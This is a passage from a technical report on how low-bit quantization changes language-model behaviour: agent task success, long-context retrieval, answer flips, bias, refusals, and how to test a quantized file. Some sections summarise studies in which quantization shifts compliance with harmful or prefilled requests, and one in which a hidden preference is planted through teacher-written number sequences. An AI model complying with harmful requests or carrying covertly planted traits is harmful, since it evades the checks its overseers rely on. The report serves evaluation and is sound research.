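GSQ-RCO's 3-bit file scored 96.9 percent on AIME's short questions, less than a point below the original model, but solved only 63 percent as many of DeepSWE's long agent tasks as the original did. One reason is that errors accumulate over far more steps in an agent task than in a single answer. If quantization added a fatal mistake to one step in 500, the model would lose 2 percent of the ten-step tasks it would otherwise have solved and 26 percent of the 150-step tasks.

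The grading adds to the effect, because an agent solves a DeepSWE task only if the program passes every test, old and new. NariQ's 2.0-bit file passed 9 percent fewer of the new tests than the original, but it solved 25 percent fewer tasks.

Limits on time and tokens also affect low-bit models more, since they generate more tokens to get the same result. A model that needs a quarter more tokens fills its context sooner and is more likely to run out of time.

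A quantized model also has to continue from its own text. The longer it writes, the further that text drifts from anything the original model would have written, and the model then has to predict tokens in contexts its calibration didn't cover. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this trajectory divergence in *Right On Q*. In a 2-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B, repetitions made up 6.7 percent of roughly the first 4,000 tokens of an answer and 21.1 percent of the tokens beyond about 8,000.

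Their tests of Qwen3 8B, which reasons before answering, include easy and hard tests of the same skill:

| Test | Original | GPTQ, 3 bits | AutoRound, 2 bits | OnQ, 2 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school math) | 95.7 | 94.9 | 60.9 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 34.0 | 90.6 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 71.9 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 44.1 |
| HumanEval+ (single functions) | 88.2 | 87.0 | 32.3 | 82.9 |
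| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 73.6 | 63.4 | 7.4 | 55.0 |

At 3 bits, GPTQ lost less than a point on school math and 14 points on AIME. It lost one point on the simpler programming tests and 10 on LiveCodeBench, where answers are about three times as long. The long tests are also harder, so length can't be the only cause. Zheng and colleagues cut off some of the untrained versions after 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768, which could have lowered those versions' scores on the long tests.

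OnQ, the paper's own method, addresses the drift with further training. The quantized model writes an answer, the original computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, including after mistakes, and training moves the quantized model's probabilities toward the original's. At 2 bits, this raised the average over nine tests to 70.7, compared with 33.9 for AutoRound, which doesn't train the model this way, and 81.8 for the original. The trained 2-bit model kept 98 percent of the original's GSM8K score but 61 percent of its AIME score.

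### Long inputs at 4 and 8 bits

Agents also have to use long contexts. The median context in a DeepSWE task is 92,000 tokens, and quantization can impair a model's use of a context that long even at 4 bits. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. In most of the tests, the model had to find one or more facts hidden in a text of 8,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, or judge claims about a whole novel.

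At 8 bits, the average loss over all tasks was less than one point. At 4 bits it was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with BNB-nf4, a format that needs no calibration text and is the default in some popular software. When the models searched for hidden facts, the losses grew with the length of the text and averaged up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. Writing was less sensitive, and the 4-bit versions lost only 1.3 to 2.1 points of factual accuracy in biographies of a few hundred tokens. Mekala and colleagues suggest that small errors in how the model encodes each token's position add up over a long text, but they did not test this.

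BNB-nf4 lowered accuracy on long texts by 14 points in widely used languages other than English, while no 4-bit method lowered it by more than 4.6 points in English.

The loss varies greatly between models, which the averages don't show. With BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on the multilingual search task, while Qwen2.5 72B, which is about the same size, gained 0.6. Qwen3.8 27B seems to be one of the more robust models at this precision. Besides Migdał's result for Q4_K_M, Kim cites tests in which NVIDIA's 4-bit version came within 1.6 points of the original on Terminal-Bench and solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks. However, Unsloth's 4.16-bit file solved 10 percent fewer DeepSWE tasks than the original.

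## Unchanged scores, changed answers

NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, but the score doesn't show whether they were the same tasks. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization methods, three at 8 bits and three at 4, to chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights. Accuracy on seven tests almost always stayed within two points of the original model's, yet on some tests up to 13.6 percent of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

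### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose the original and a quantized version each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly:

| | Quantized right | Quantized wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of 100 questions, the quantized model got ten wrong that the original had gotten right and ten right that the original had gotten wrong, so the flip rate is 20 percent. The flip rate between two models that both score 70 percent could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. A switch from one wrong option to another doesn't count as a flip. Counting these switches would raise the flip rates Dutta and colleagues report on MMLU by about 40 percent.

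The table gives their results for Llama 2 70B Chat in the 4-bit format of the bitsandbytes software:

| Test | Original | 4 bits | Flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 82.2 | 81.3 | 2.8% |
| TriviaQA | 75.4 | 74.1 | 4.7% |
| MMLU | 63.2 | 62.4 | 5.7% |
| Winogrande | 74.9 | 74.9 | 5.8% |
| GSM8K | 43.3 | 44.2 | 18.3% |

On Winogrande, where the model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, the score was exactly the same. On GSM8K, the 4-bit version scored slightly higher, although about 240 of the 1,319 problems flipped. Harder tests generally had more flips.

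Flip rates depended on more than the number of bits per weight. The 13.6 percent comes from Llama 2 7B with SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. With GPTQ at 8 bits, which leaves the activations at 16 bits, no model's flip rate on MMLU exceeded 1.4 percent.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities that Llama 2 13B gave to the tokens of a Wikipedia text. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level because increases and decreases cancelled out, but the share of tokens that the model would have chosen itself fell from 61 to 22 percent.

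### Reading the answers

Dutta and colleagues tested longer answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations with two questions each, and had GPT-4 score the answers out of ten. Llama 2 70B Chat averaged 7.43 at 16 bits and 7.02 in the 4-bit bitsandbytes format. That 0.4-point loss could be noise. GPT-4 also rated Llama 2 13B Chat 0.3 points higher at 4 bits than at 16, a gain the researchers attribute to noise in its scoring.

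They then read the 70B model's answers themselves and found the 4-bit ones clearly worse than the unquantized ones. The 4-bit model often ignored instructions, made more mistakes and rambled more. Asked for a story that begins with a given sentence, it began with a different one. Asked for books published after 1980, it listed some from 1954. When converting phone ratings to letter grades, it gave a phone rated 8.2 a B and one rated 8.0 a B+. The quality of the 8-bit answers fell between that of the 4-bit and unquantized ones.

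The comparison has limits, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge some of them, including that it is subjective. They print ten examples out of about 30 questions with similar problems. The 4-bit version was not always worse, and it solved a small algebra problem that the 8-bit version got wrong. Their grading also looks generous to the original 16-bit model in at least one case. On a question about what happens to a satellite's orbit if its speed decreases, they count only the 16-bit answer as correct because it concludes that the radius and the period both increase. But its explanation is also bad physics, since it claims that the satellite's potential energy stays constant and then that the satellite has to climb.

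Still, a model's failure to follow instructions is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and neither MMLU nor HellaSwag tests for it.

### Why uncertain answers flip

A small shift in probability can swap the order of two answer options that the original model gives 36 and 34 percent, but not two that it gives 90 and 5 percent. Dutta and colleagues call the gap between the two most likely options the top margin. For Llama 2 70B Chat on MMLU, the top margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

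This also explains why gains nearly balance losses, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right. Out of 1,000 MMLU questions, the original 70B model answered 632 correctly and 368 incorrectly. The 4-bit version changed about 32 of the right answers (5.0 percent) and about 49 of the wrong ones (13.2 percent), because the model was less sure of the wrong ones. About 24 of those 49 became right, more than the 16 expected if the model had picked among the other three options at random, because the options it had nearly chosen before were more likely to be right.

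Suppose the original model scores one option higher than another by a margin m, and rounding adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to that margin. The order of the two options then flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 31 percent when m is half of σ, 16 percent when m equals σ and 2.3 percent when m is twice σ.

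*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies this formula to quantized reward models, which score other models' answers. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89 to 100 percent of the flips had an original margin below 2σ. The formula works less well for model judges. For one 4-bit judge with 3 billion weights, it predicted that 23.6 percent of the verdicts would flip, but 37.6 percent did.

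The noise grows quickly as the number of bits falls. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports flip rates of 0.5 percent at 8 bits, 5.4 percent at 4 and 15.3 percent at 3 for a small model that makes choices but does not write text. Besides scattering the margins, rounding lowered them by an average of 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.43 at 4 and 1.23 at 3, so the errors were no longer neutral at low precision.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines individual tokens in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the top token changed was almost equal to the average total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original's and the copy's token probabilities. If the original gives three tokens 90, 6 and 4 percent and the quantized model gives them 90, 2 and 8, the total variation at that position is 4 percent.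 When it averages 4 percent over a whole text, about 4 percent of the top tokens change. With plain rounding to 2 bits, 94 to 100 percent of the top tokens changed. Narrow margins between the top candidates don't explain these changes, because even the tokens the original was sure of changed.

### Answers that change without quantization

Answers can also change when the same weights run in different software, or when the software is restarted. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this on two Cloudflare decision models, with 9 and 27 billion weights. Decision models choose from a fixed list of options, for example to decide whether an agent should call a tool. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed, including changes from one wrong option to another, which the flip rate leaves out.

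| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the program vLLM, 16 bits | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4 bits | 20 | 22 |
| Other software (llama.cpp), 16 bits | 6 | 16 |
| Eight questions at a time instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Q8_0 instead of 16 bits | 21 | 25 |
| Q4_K_M instead of 16 bits | 139 | 84 |

The 8-bit file changed about 1 percent of the decisions, only slightly more than restarting a 4-bit model in vLLM did. The 4-bit file changed 3.5 to 5.8 percent, far more than any of the other sources did.

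On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 27B model's Q4_K_M file answered only six fewer correctly than the original. But it missed 436 questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 430 that the original had missed.

### Correctness Agreement from 8 bits to 2

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) propose Correctness Agreement, the share of questions that a model and its quantized version both answer correctly. It is 60 percent in the invented example above. They compared four models with eight llama.cpp versions of each, from Q8_0 to Q2_K. The highest agreement was 68.2 percent, for a Q6_K version of Mistral 7B on ARC's science questions, and from this they infer a flip rate of 31.8 percent.

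This inference is mistaken, because the remaining 31.8 percent includes questions that both models got wrong. The flip rate is the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the agreement. For this version it is 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4 percent. The same calculation for ARC gives:

| Flip rate against the original | Q8_0 | Q4_K | Q3_K | Q2_K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 22% | 24% | 28% |
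| Vicuna 7B | 27% | 28% | 28% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 22% | 22% | 25% |

Even these figures are far too high to be the effect of quantization, since an 8-bit file should flip about 1 percent of the answers, not 16 to 27 percent. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 81.1 percent on ARC in its original form but 64.2 percent as Q8_0, whereas the two scored practically the same in Kurt's tests of the Instruct version. Rababah and colleagues probably tested the original models in a different set-up from the llama.cpp files.

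The Winogrande results have a further problem, which is that Vicuna was close to guessing. The paper reports that it scored 52 percent on these two-option questions both at 16 bits and as Q6_K, with an agreement of only 29 percent. Two models that guess independently with that accuracy would both be right on 0.52 × 0.52 = 27 percent of the questions.

The differences between the quantized files are more useful, because all of them ran in llama.cpp. For the two Llama models, scores change little down to Q3_K and drop clearly at Q2_K. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on ARC fell from 62.8 percent with Q8_0 to 54.2 percent with Q2_K, so at least 8.6 percent of its answers must have changed.

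### Answers about social groups

Flips can cancel out in a measure of bias as they do in accuracy. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten chat models, all at 4 or 8 bits, on 13 sets of questions about social groups. One set describes ambiguous situations and asks, for example, which of two people is to blame. The unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

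In one set of conversations, up to 21 percent of the responses changed between biased and unbiased, although the average bias score did not change significantly. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified the responses as harmful or not. On some of the sets with written answers, only 40 to 55 percent of the changes it reported were real, so 21 percent may be an overestimate. In two sets where the researchers read the choice directly from the model's probabilities, 13 to 14 percent of the responses flipped.

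Responses again flipped more often when the original model was uncertain, flipping 10 to 21 percent of the time when it was very unsure and mostly less than 2 percent of the time when it was confident. Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its responses flipped. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause of flips.

An average over all groups can also hide opposite changes in individual groups. Across all models, the share of biased responses fell by 1.1 percent for short people and rose by 1.6 percent for men. In one 4-bit version it fell by 14.1 percent for short people, and in another it rose by 18.6 percent for men. The 4-bit figures are the extremes among many combinations of model, method and group, so they are probably partly due to chance.

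At lower bit counts, the averages change too. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B to continue 160 articles that open with a stereotype, such as a tirade against parents of a particular religion. At 16 bits, 86 percent of Qwen's answers and 63 percent of Gemma's challenged the stereotype, corrected it or declined to continue. Claude and Gemini labeled the answers. The table shows changes from the original in percentage points, based on Claude's labels. Bonsai 27B is a 1-bit model that its developer made by further training Qwen3.6 27B.

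| Version | Bits per weight | Rebuttals | Rebuttals, without repeated prompts | Endorsements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, "3-bit" file | 4.0 | +4.4 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Gemma, "2-bit" file | 2.2 | −27.6 | −27.5 | +16.9 |
| Qwen, "3-bit" file | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen, "2-bit" file | 2.8 | −24.8 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, "1-bit" file | 2.3 | −53.7 | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Bonsai 27B | 1.1 | −28.4 | −25.0 | +20.4 |

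The rebuttals held up down to 4.0 bits per weight but got much worse at 2.8 bits and below. Ferrara tested nothing in between, so the study does not show how a file between 3 and 4 bits would do.

The loss also takes different forms. In the 2.8-bit Qwen file, a quarter of the answers only repeated the opening of the article. When the model continued the article, it rebutted the stereotype almost as often as before, so the loss came more from failing to continue than from a change in the views expressed. Gemma at 2.2 bits kept writing but endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 points with Claude as judge and only 5 with Gemini. Bonsai's endorsements rose by 17 to 20 points under both judges, but it is a trained model, not an ordinary file.

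Short tests would have missed the problem in the 2.8-bit file, because it refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and chose unbiased options about as often as the original. Before Ferrara introduced a rule for repeated prompts, Claude, one of the two judges, counted 55 of them in this file's answers as endorsements. One person checked 80 of the labels and found that both judges labeled too many answers as rebuttals, so the study reports only differences measured by the same judge.

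### Random errors of the same size

If any small disturbance flips uncertain answers, a 4-bit model might behave differently from the original simply because its weights are slightly off, whatever the pattern of the errors. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on the refusals of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each.

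Compliance with harmful requests shifted in opposite directions in two of the 4-bit versions. Kaya gave Qwen2.5 3B harmful requests and prefilled the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The original then wrote harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases and the 4-bit version in 24.2 percent. On 400 prompts that try to trick a model into complying, without a prefilled answer, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 45.0 percent to 34.8 percent. This did not make the model safer overall, because it also refused more harmless requests in the same style, 15.2 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

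For these two cases, Kaya built models with fake rounding errors. Let W be the original weights and E the error that 4-bit rounding adds to them, so that the quantized weights are W + E. In the invented block from the first section, 2-bit rounding turned 0.03 into 0.08, an error of +0.05. The controls are:

- the mirror, W − E, which reverses every error, so that 0.03 becomes −0.02
- three shuffled versions, which hand the same errors to other weights in the same group of 64
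- three versions with random noise from a bell curve, scaled to the same overall size as E in each row of weights
- versions with half and twice the real error

All except those in the last group disturb the weights exactly as much as rounding does. If they shifted refusals in the same direction as the 4-bit model, the shift would be the model's general response to damage. The results, in percentage points, were:

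| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, harmful continuations | Llama 3.2 3B, compliance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Six random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random versions, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

Shuffled and random errors cause shifts that average close to zero, the mirrored error causes a shift in the opposite direction, and the effect grows with the size of the error. Kaya concludes that both shifts come from the specific rounding errors.

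Random noise of the same size as the quantization error moved Llama's compliance by as much as 7 points, so the 4-bit shift is not far outside the range that noise produced. If the quantization error were a seventh random draw, it would have the largest effect one time in seven. Kaya also chose these two cases because they had already shown a shift. The results fit the idea that each 4-bit version acts like one draw of noise. Its effect would be real and repeatable for that version, but not predictable from the model or the number of bits. Q4_K_M, at 5 bits per weight, shifted neither model.

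### A learned preference at 3 and 2 bits

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, followed a trait they had put into a model. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on number sequences written by a teacher, a copy of the same model that they had told to love pandas. The sequences never mention pandas, but models can pick up such preferences from a teacher's output. Two models trained this way named the panda as their favorite animal more than half the time. Two controls, trained on sequences from a teacher without the preference, did so 17 percent of the time. In the results below for 4 bits and fewer, the output layer stays at 16 bits.

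| Version | Controls | Trained models |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% |
| 8 bits, HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 2.7% | 16.2%, 10.7% |
| 2 bits, HQQ | 0% | 0%, 0% |

At 4 bits, HQQ strengthened the preference and NF4 halved how often the models said "panda", although the two methods' errors differed in size by at most 4 percent. When Kaya shuffled HQQ's errors, the gap between the trained models and the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its 16-bit value.

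The model was already failing when the trait seemed to fade at 3 bits and disappear at 2. At 3 bits, the controls and the untrained model hardly ever said "panda" either. The gap shrank from about 37 points to between 8 and 14, but the trained models were still four to six times as likely as the controls to name the panda, compared with three times at 16 bits. At 2 bits, none of the models produced a valid one-word answer, so the zero isn't evidence that the trait is gone. The same caution applies to any unwanted behavior that seems to vanish at 2 bits, because a model that can't write a sentence can't write harmful text either.

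Masud and Shefa trained a preference openly, using texts that mention pandas. It was about five times less sensitive to the choice of quantizer, possibly because training it required smaller changes to the weights.

### Harm or rewording

Most differences between an original model's text and a quantized model's text are harmless. Kaya's 8-bit versions predicted text as well as the originals, but only 7 to 35 percent of their replies matched the originals' token for token. The judge's label, such as "complies" or "refuses", changed in both directions for 3 to 10 percent of the prompts, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

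Random sampling changes labels too. Two sampled runs of the original Llama 3.2 3B received different labels on 18.9 percent of Kaya's prompts, while the original and the 4-bit version differed on 19.4 percent. By this measure, switching to the 4-bit version changed the answers about as much as sampling the original again.

Flips are evidence of harm when many more answers get worse than get better. If L answers got worse and G got better, the ratio (L − G)/√(L + G) rarely exceeds 2 by chance. The 27B decision model, with 436 worse and 430 better, has a ratio of 0.2. Llama 2 70B Chat lost about 450 MMLU answers at 4 bits and gained 340, a ratio of 3.9, so its drop of 0.8 points, though small, is almost certainly real.

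The ratio and the flip rate, like KL divergence, do not measure how serious a change is. Even when the ratio is near zero, quantization can cause problems for someone who depends on particular answers. A company that has checked 500 typical requests against the original model may find that a few dozen now get different answers, and equally many improvements on requests it never makes do not help it.

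## Choosing and testing a low-bit model for a given amount of memory

A 24 GB graphics card has room for Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits and a fairly long conversation, but a 16 GB card does not. The owner of a 16 GB card has to choose between a large model at about 3 bits per weight and a smaller one at 4 or 8 bits. Published scores can narrow the choice to two or three files, but the owner can only decide between them by testing them on their own tasks.

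### What fits on the card

The card has to hold the weights, the context cache and some working memory. Migdał puts the cache of Qwen3.8 27B at about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens when the software keeps it at 16 bits. The table allows a guessed 1 GB for working memory and divides the rest among the model's 26.9 billion weights.

| Context (tokens) | Cache (GB) | Room for the file, 16 GB card | Bits per weight | Room for the file, 24 GB card | Bits per weight |
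|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 2.3 | 12.7 GB | 3.8 | 20.7 GB | 6.2 |
| 64,000 | 4.6 | 10.4 GB | 3.1 | 18.4 GB | 5.5 |
| 96,000 | 6.9 | 8.1 GB | 2.4 | 16.1 GB | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 9.2 | 5.8 GB | 1.7 | 13.8 GB | 4.1 |

Graphics card makers measure memory in units about 7 percent larger than the gigabytes on download pages, so a card has 1 to 2 GB more than the table assumes. A screen attached to the card uses some of the extra memory.

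On the 24 GB card, the 17 GB Q4_K_M file leaves room for 64,000 tokens of context. It matched the original model on Terminal-Bench, so there is little reason to use fewer bits unless the work needs a longer context.

On a 16 GB card, using more bits per weight leaves less room for context. ISTA-DASLab's *Qwen3.8-27B-GSQ-RCO-GGUF* includes files in four sizes. The 3.5-bit file (11.8 GB) fits with 32,000 tokens of context, and the 3.0-bit file (10.1 GB) fits with 64,000. The extra half bit per weight takes up 1.7 GB, as much memory as 23,000 tokens of context. At 96,000 tokens, roughly what a DeepSWE task needs, even the 2.5-bit file (8.4 GB) is slightly too large.

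Storing the cache in 8 bits roughly halves its size, which would make room for the 3.0-bit file at 96,000 tokens. There is little evidence that this is harmless. In *Qwen Real-World Accuracy Evals*, a small test built from one developer's own work, two set-ups with an 8-bit cache and one with a 16-bit cache each passed 36 of 39 checks. Do Code That Matters' *How I Run Local LLMs for Coding (and Why the Quant Matters)* describes a 4-bit cache that lets a Q4_K_M file of the 27B model run with 200,000 tokens of context and about 1 GB to spare, but the answers may still be worse.

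If the file is too big for the graphics card's memory, the software can keep part of it in system memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026) describes running a 17 GB file of Qwen3.5 27B on a 16 GB card. The model, which reasons before it answers, produced nothing useful within the 300-second limit.

### A larger model at 3 bits or a smaller one at 8

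The number of weights that fit, in billions, is the space in gigabytes times 8, divided by the bits per weight. A 16 GB card with 64,000 tokens of context has 10.4 GB left, which could hold 27 billion weights at 3.1 bits, 17 billion at 4.9 or about 10 billion at 8.5.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Exploring the Trade-Offs* that quantized large models generally outperform smaller unquantized ones, except at following instructions (IFEval) and avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA). The table compares some of their results for larger models quantized to 4 bits with AWQ and smaller models at 16 bits. Each cell lists the larger model first.

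| Larger model, 4 bits | Smaller model, 16 bits | Average of six tests | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B (1.5 GB) | Llama 3.2 1B (2 GB) | 59.8 / 47.8 | 51.5 / 41.6 | 49.0 / 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4 GB) | Llama 3.2 3B (6 GB) | 67.4 / 61.5 | 48.0 / 53.6 | 51.9 / 47.8 |
| Llama 2 13B (6.5 GB) | Llama 2 7B (14 GB) | 57.8 / 53.1 | 33.3 / 35.3 | 43.6 / 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (202.5 GB) | Llama 3.1 70B (140 GB) | 82.2 / 78.8 | 47.5 / 75.5 | 64.3 / 59.9 |

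The larger model has the higher average in all four pairs and takes less space in three of them. The two exceptions, TruthfulQA and IFEval, partly reflect gaps between the original models. On TruthfulQA, the 4-bit model loses only in the Llama 2 pair, where the original 13B model (44.0) already scored below the 7B one. On IFEval, the original Llama 3.1 8B (50.1) also scored below the newer 3B model. The 405B model lost 29 points with AWQ but only 3 with GPTQ at the same number of bits, so something probably went wrong in the AWQ run.

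These comparisons stop at 4 bits. Davidsson and Nugues's 2026 results go down to about 3 bits, where the larger model loses its advantage. Their Q2_K file of Gemma 2 27B, at 3.1 bits per weight, takes about 10.5 GB and scored 42.9 percent on MMLU-Pro. The Q8_0 file of Gemma 2 9B takes about 10 GB and scored 45.0 percent. With 1,400 questions that is close to a tie, but the smaller model also had the lower perplexity. The Llama 3 comparison is less favorable to the larger model. The 70B version at Q2_K takes about 26 GB and scored only half a point more than the 8B version at Q8_0, which takes less than 9 GB. At about 4 bits, Gemma 2 27B again scored higher than the 9B model, with 48.1 percent in a file of roughly 13.5 GB.

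Newer files lose less at 3 bits. ISTA-DASLab reports these scores for Qwen3.8 27B:

| File | Bits per weight | Size (GB) | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 16 | 53.8 | 89.9 | 85.7 |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_S | 3.50 | 11.8 | 89.4 | 85.7 |
| Unsloth UD-IQ3_S | 3.52 | 12.0 | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 10.1 | 88.9 | 84.6 |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.88 | 9.8 | 86.9 | 82.3 |
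| GSQ-RCO IQ2_XS | 2.50 | 8.4 | 84.9 | 76.6 |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_S | 2.49 | 8.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

A half-point difference on GPQA Diamond is one question. ISTA-DASLab calls its 3.5-bit file "task-lossless" based on tests that need only one answer per question, but its 3.0-bit file did far worse than the original on DeepSWE's long tasks. The group did not test a smaller model for comparison. The Kaitchup tested several sizes of Qwen3.5 but gave the small models more questions than the large ones, so the scores for small and large models come from partly different tests.

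For short questions on a 16 GB card, the 27B model at 3.5 bits is probably the best first candidate. For agent work, the choice is much less clear because the context takes up so much memory that the 27B model has to drop to 3 bits or below. A model with 9 to 14 billion weights at 5 to 8 bits is also worth testing for that use.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A quick check can rule out broken files before further testing. *auto-bench* (2026) ran 22 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-2B on one easy task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to see whether they could make basic tool calls. A check like this can identify unusable files, but one task isn't enough to rank the files that pass.

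The real test takes more work:

1. Collect 100 to 200 tasks from the work the model will do, at their full length and in the languages it will meet. In localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, long documents and non-Latin scripts degraded fastest. Even the 8-bit file had a KL divergence of 0.466 on long documents, compared with 0.069 on science questions.
2. Give the original and the quantized version the same prompts, with the same software, chat template, context size, token limit and sampling settings. Someone without the memory for the original can rent a GPU. Long tasks make this expensive, and Migdał paid $804 to run it on Terminal-Bench. The Q8_0 file is a cheaper substitute, because 8-bit files change very few answers.
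3. Let each version answer every task three to five times with random sampling, so that one lucky answer doesn't decide the task.
4. Count malformed and unfinished answers separately. These include empty answers, answers that stop at the token limit, loops, and tool calls the program can't read.
5. Grade the other answers without knowing which version wrote them.

Since both versions do the same tasks, the comparison should use the pairs. Suppose that 200 tasks give this result, with one verdict per task:

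| | Quantized solved | Quantized failed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original solved | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Original failed | 10 | 46 | 56 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The original solved 72 percent and the quantized version 65 percent. McNemar's test uses only the 34 tasks on which the two disagree. Its statistic is the square of the flip ratio (L − G)/√(L + G), here with 24 losses and 10 gains:

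(24 − 10)² / 34 = 5.8.

The test statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5 percent of the time. An exact calculation is safer for small numbers. The chance that 34 fair coin tosses split 24 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 2.4 percent. The loss is therefore probably real, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points. A comparison that treats the two scores as coming from different tasks gives a p-value of 13 percent and does not detect the loss.

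Pairing helps much less when there are few tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks. If the original and quantized versions each solve 65, including six that the other fails, the difference is zero with a 95 percent interval of 7.6 points either way. With 12 tasks on which the versions disagree, a significant loss requires a split of at least 10 to 2, which would lower the quantized version's score from 73 to 64 percent. If the versions disagree on 15 percent of tasks, detecting a 10-point loss with 80 percent probability takes about 115 tasks, and detecting a 5-point loss takes about 470.

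If each version attempts every task three times, the tester should compute each version's success rate on each task, subtract one version's rate from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the resulting 89 or 200 differences, one per task. McNemar's test on all the attempts together would make the result look more certain than it is, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

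If none of *n* test answers is broken, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Sixty clean answers therefore rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent, and a much lower rate would still affect an agent that makes 150 tool calls per task.

### Faults that look like quantization loss

In 2024, many users complained that quantized models were clearly worse than their originals. In response, Red Hat, which makes software for running such models, ran more than half a million evaluations of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 4 bits. It traced many of the complaints to overly sensitive tests, badly tuned quantization and models that react strongly to the format of the chat template.

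*Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) shows how much tuning can matter. Lee, Park and colleagues had found a 10-point loss for the 405B model with weights and activations at 8 bits, which Kurtić and colleagues reduced to 0.7 points. On IFEval, their 4-bit version of the same model scored 88.0, slightly above the original's 87.7. Their 4-bit version of the 8B model kept 98.7 percent of the original's average on one group of tests and 96.1 percent on a harder group. The 96.1 percent figure is the better guide because the researchers had used the first group to choose their settings. They tested nothing below 4 bits, where good tuning probably matters more but can't be expected to recover as much of the loss.

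**Chat template.** Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the template is the code that inserts these markers. With the wrong template, the model receives text in a format it was not trained on, and it may ignore instructions, write the user's next message or fail to stop. A 2-bit model may also do these things with the correct template.

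**Context window.** Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has a default context window of 2,048 tokens, according to its *FAQ*. When a conversation is longer, the program drops the oldest messages without an error or visible warning, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*. The model then answers sensibly about the end of the conversation but without access to its beginning. A small window can also cut off the model's output. In *Gemma 4 vs Qwen3.5*, a coding test, an 8,000-token window cut off correct code in the middle of a function, which at first looked like poor model quality. A simple check is to put a code word in the first message of a conversation as long as the real ones and ask for it at the end.

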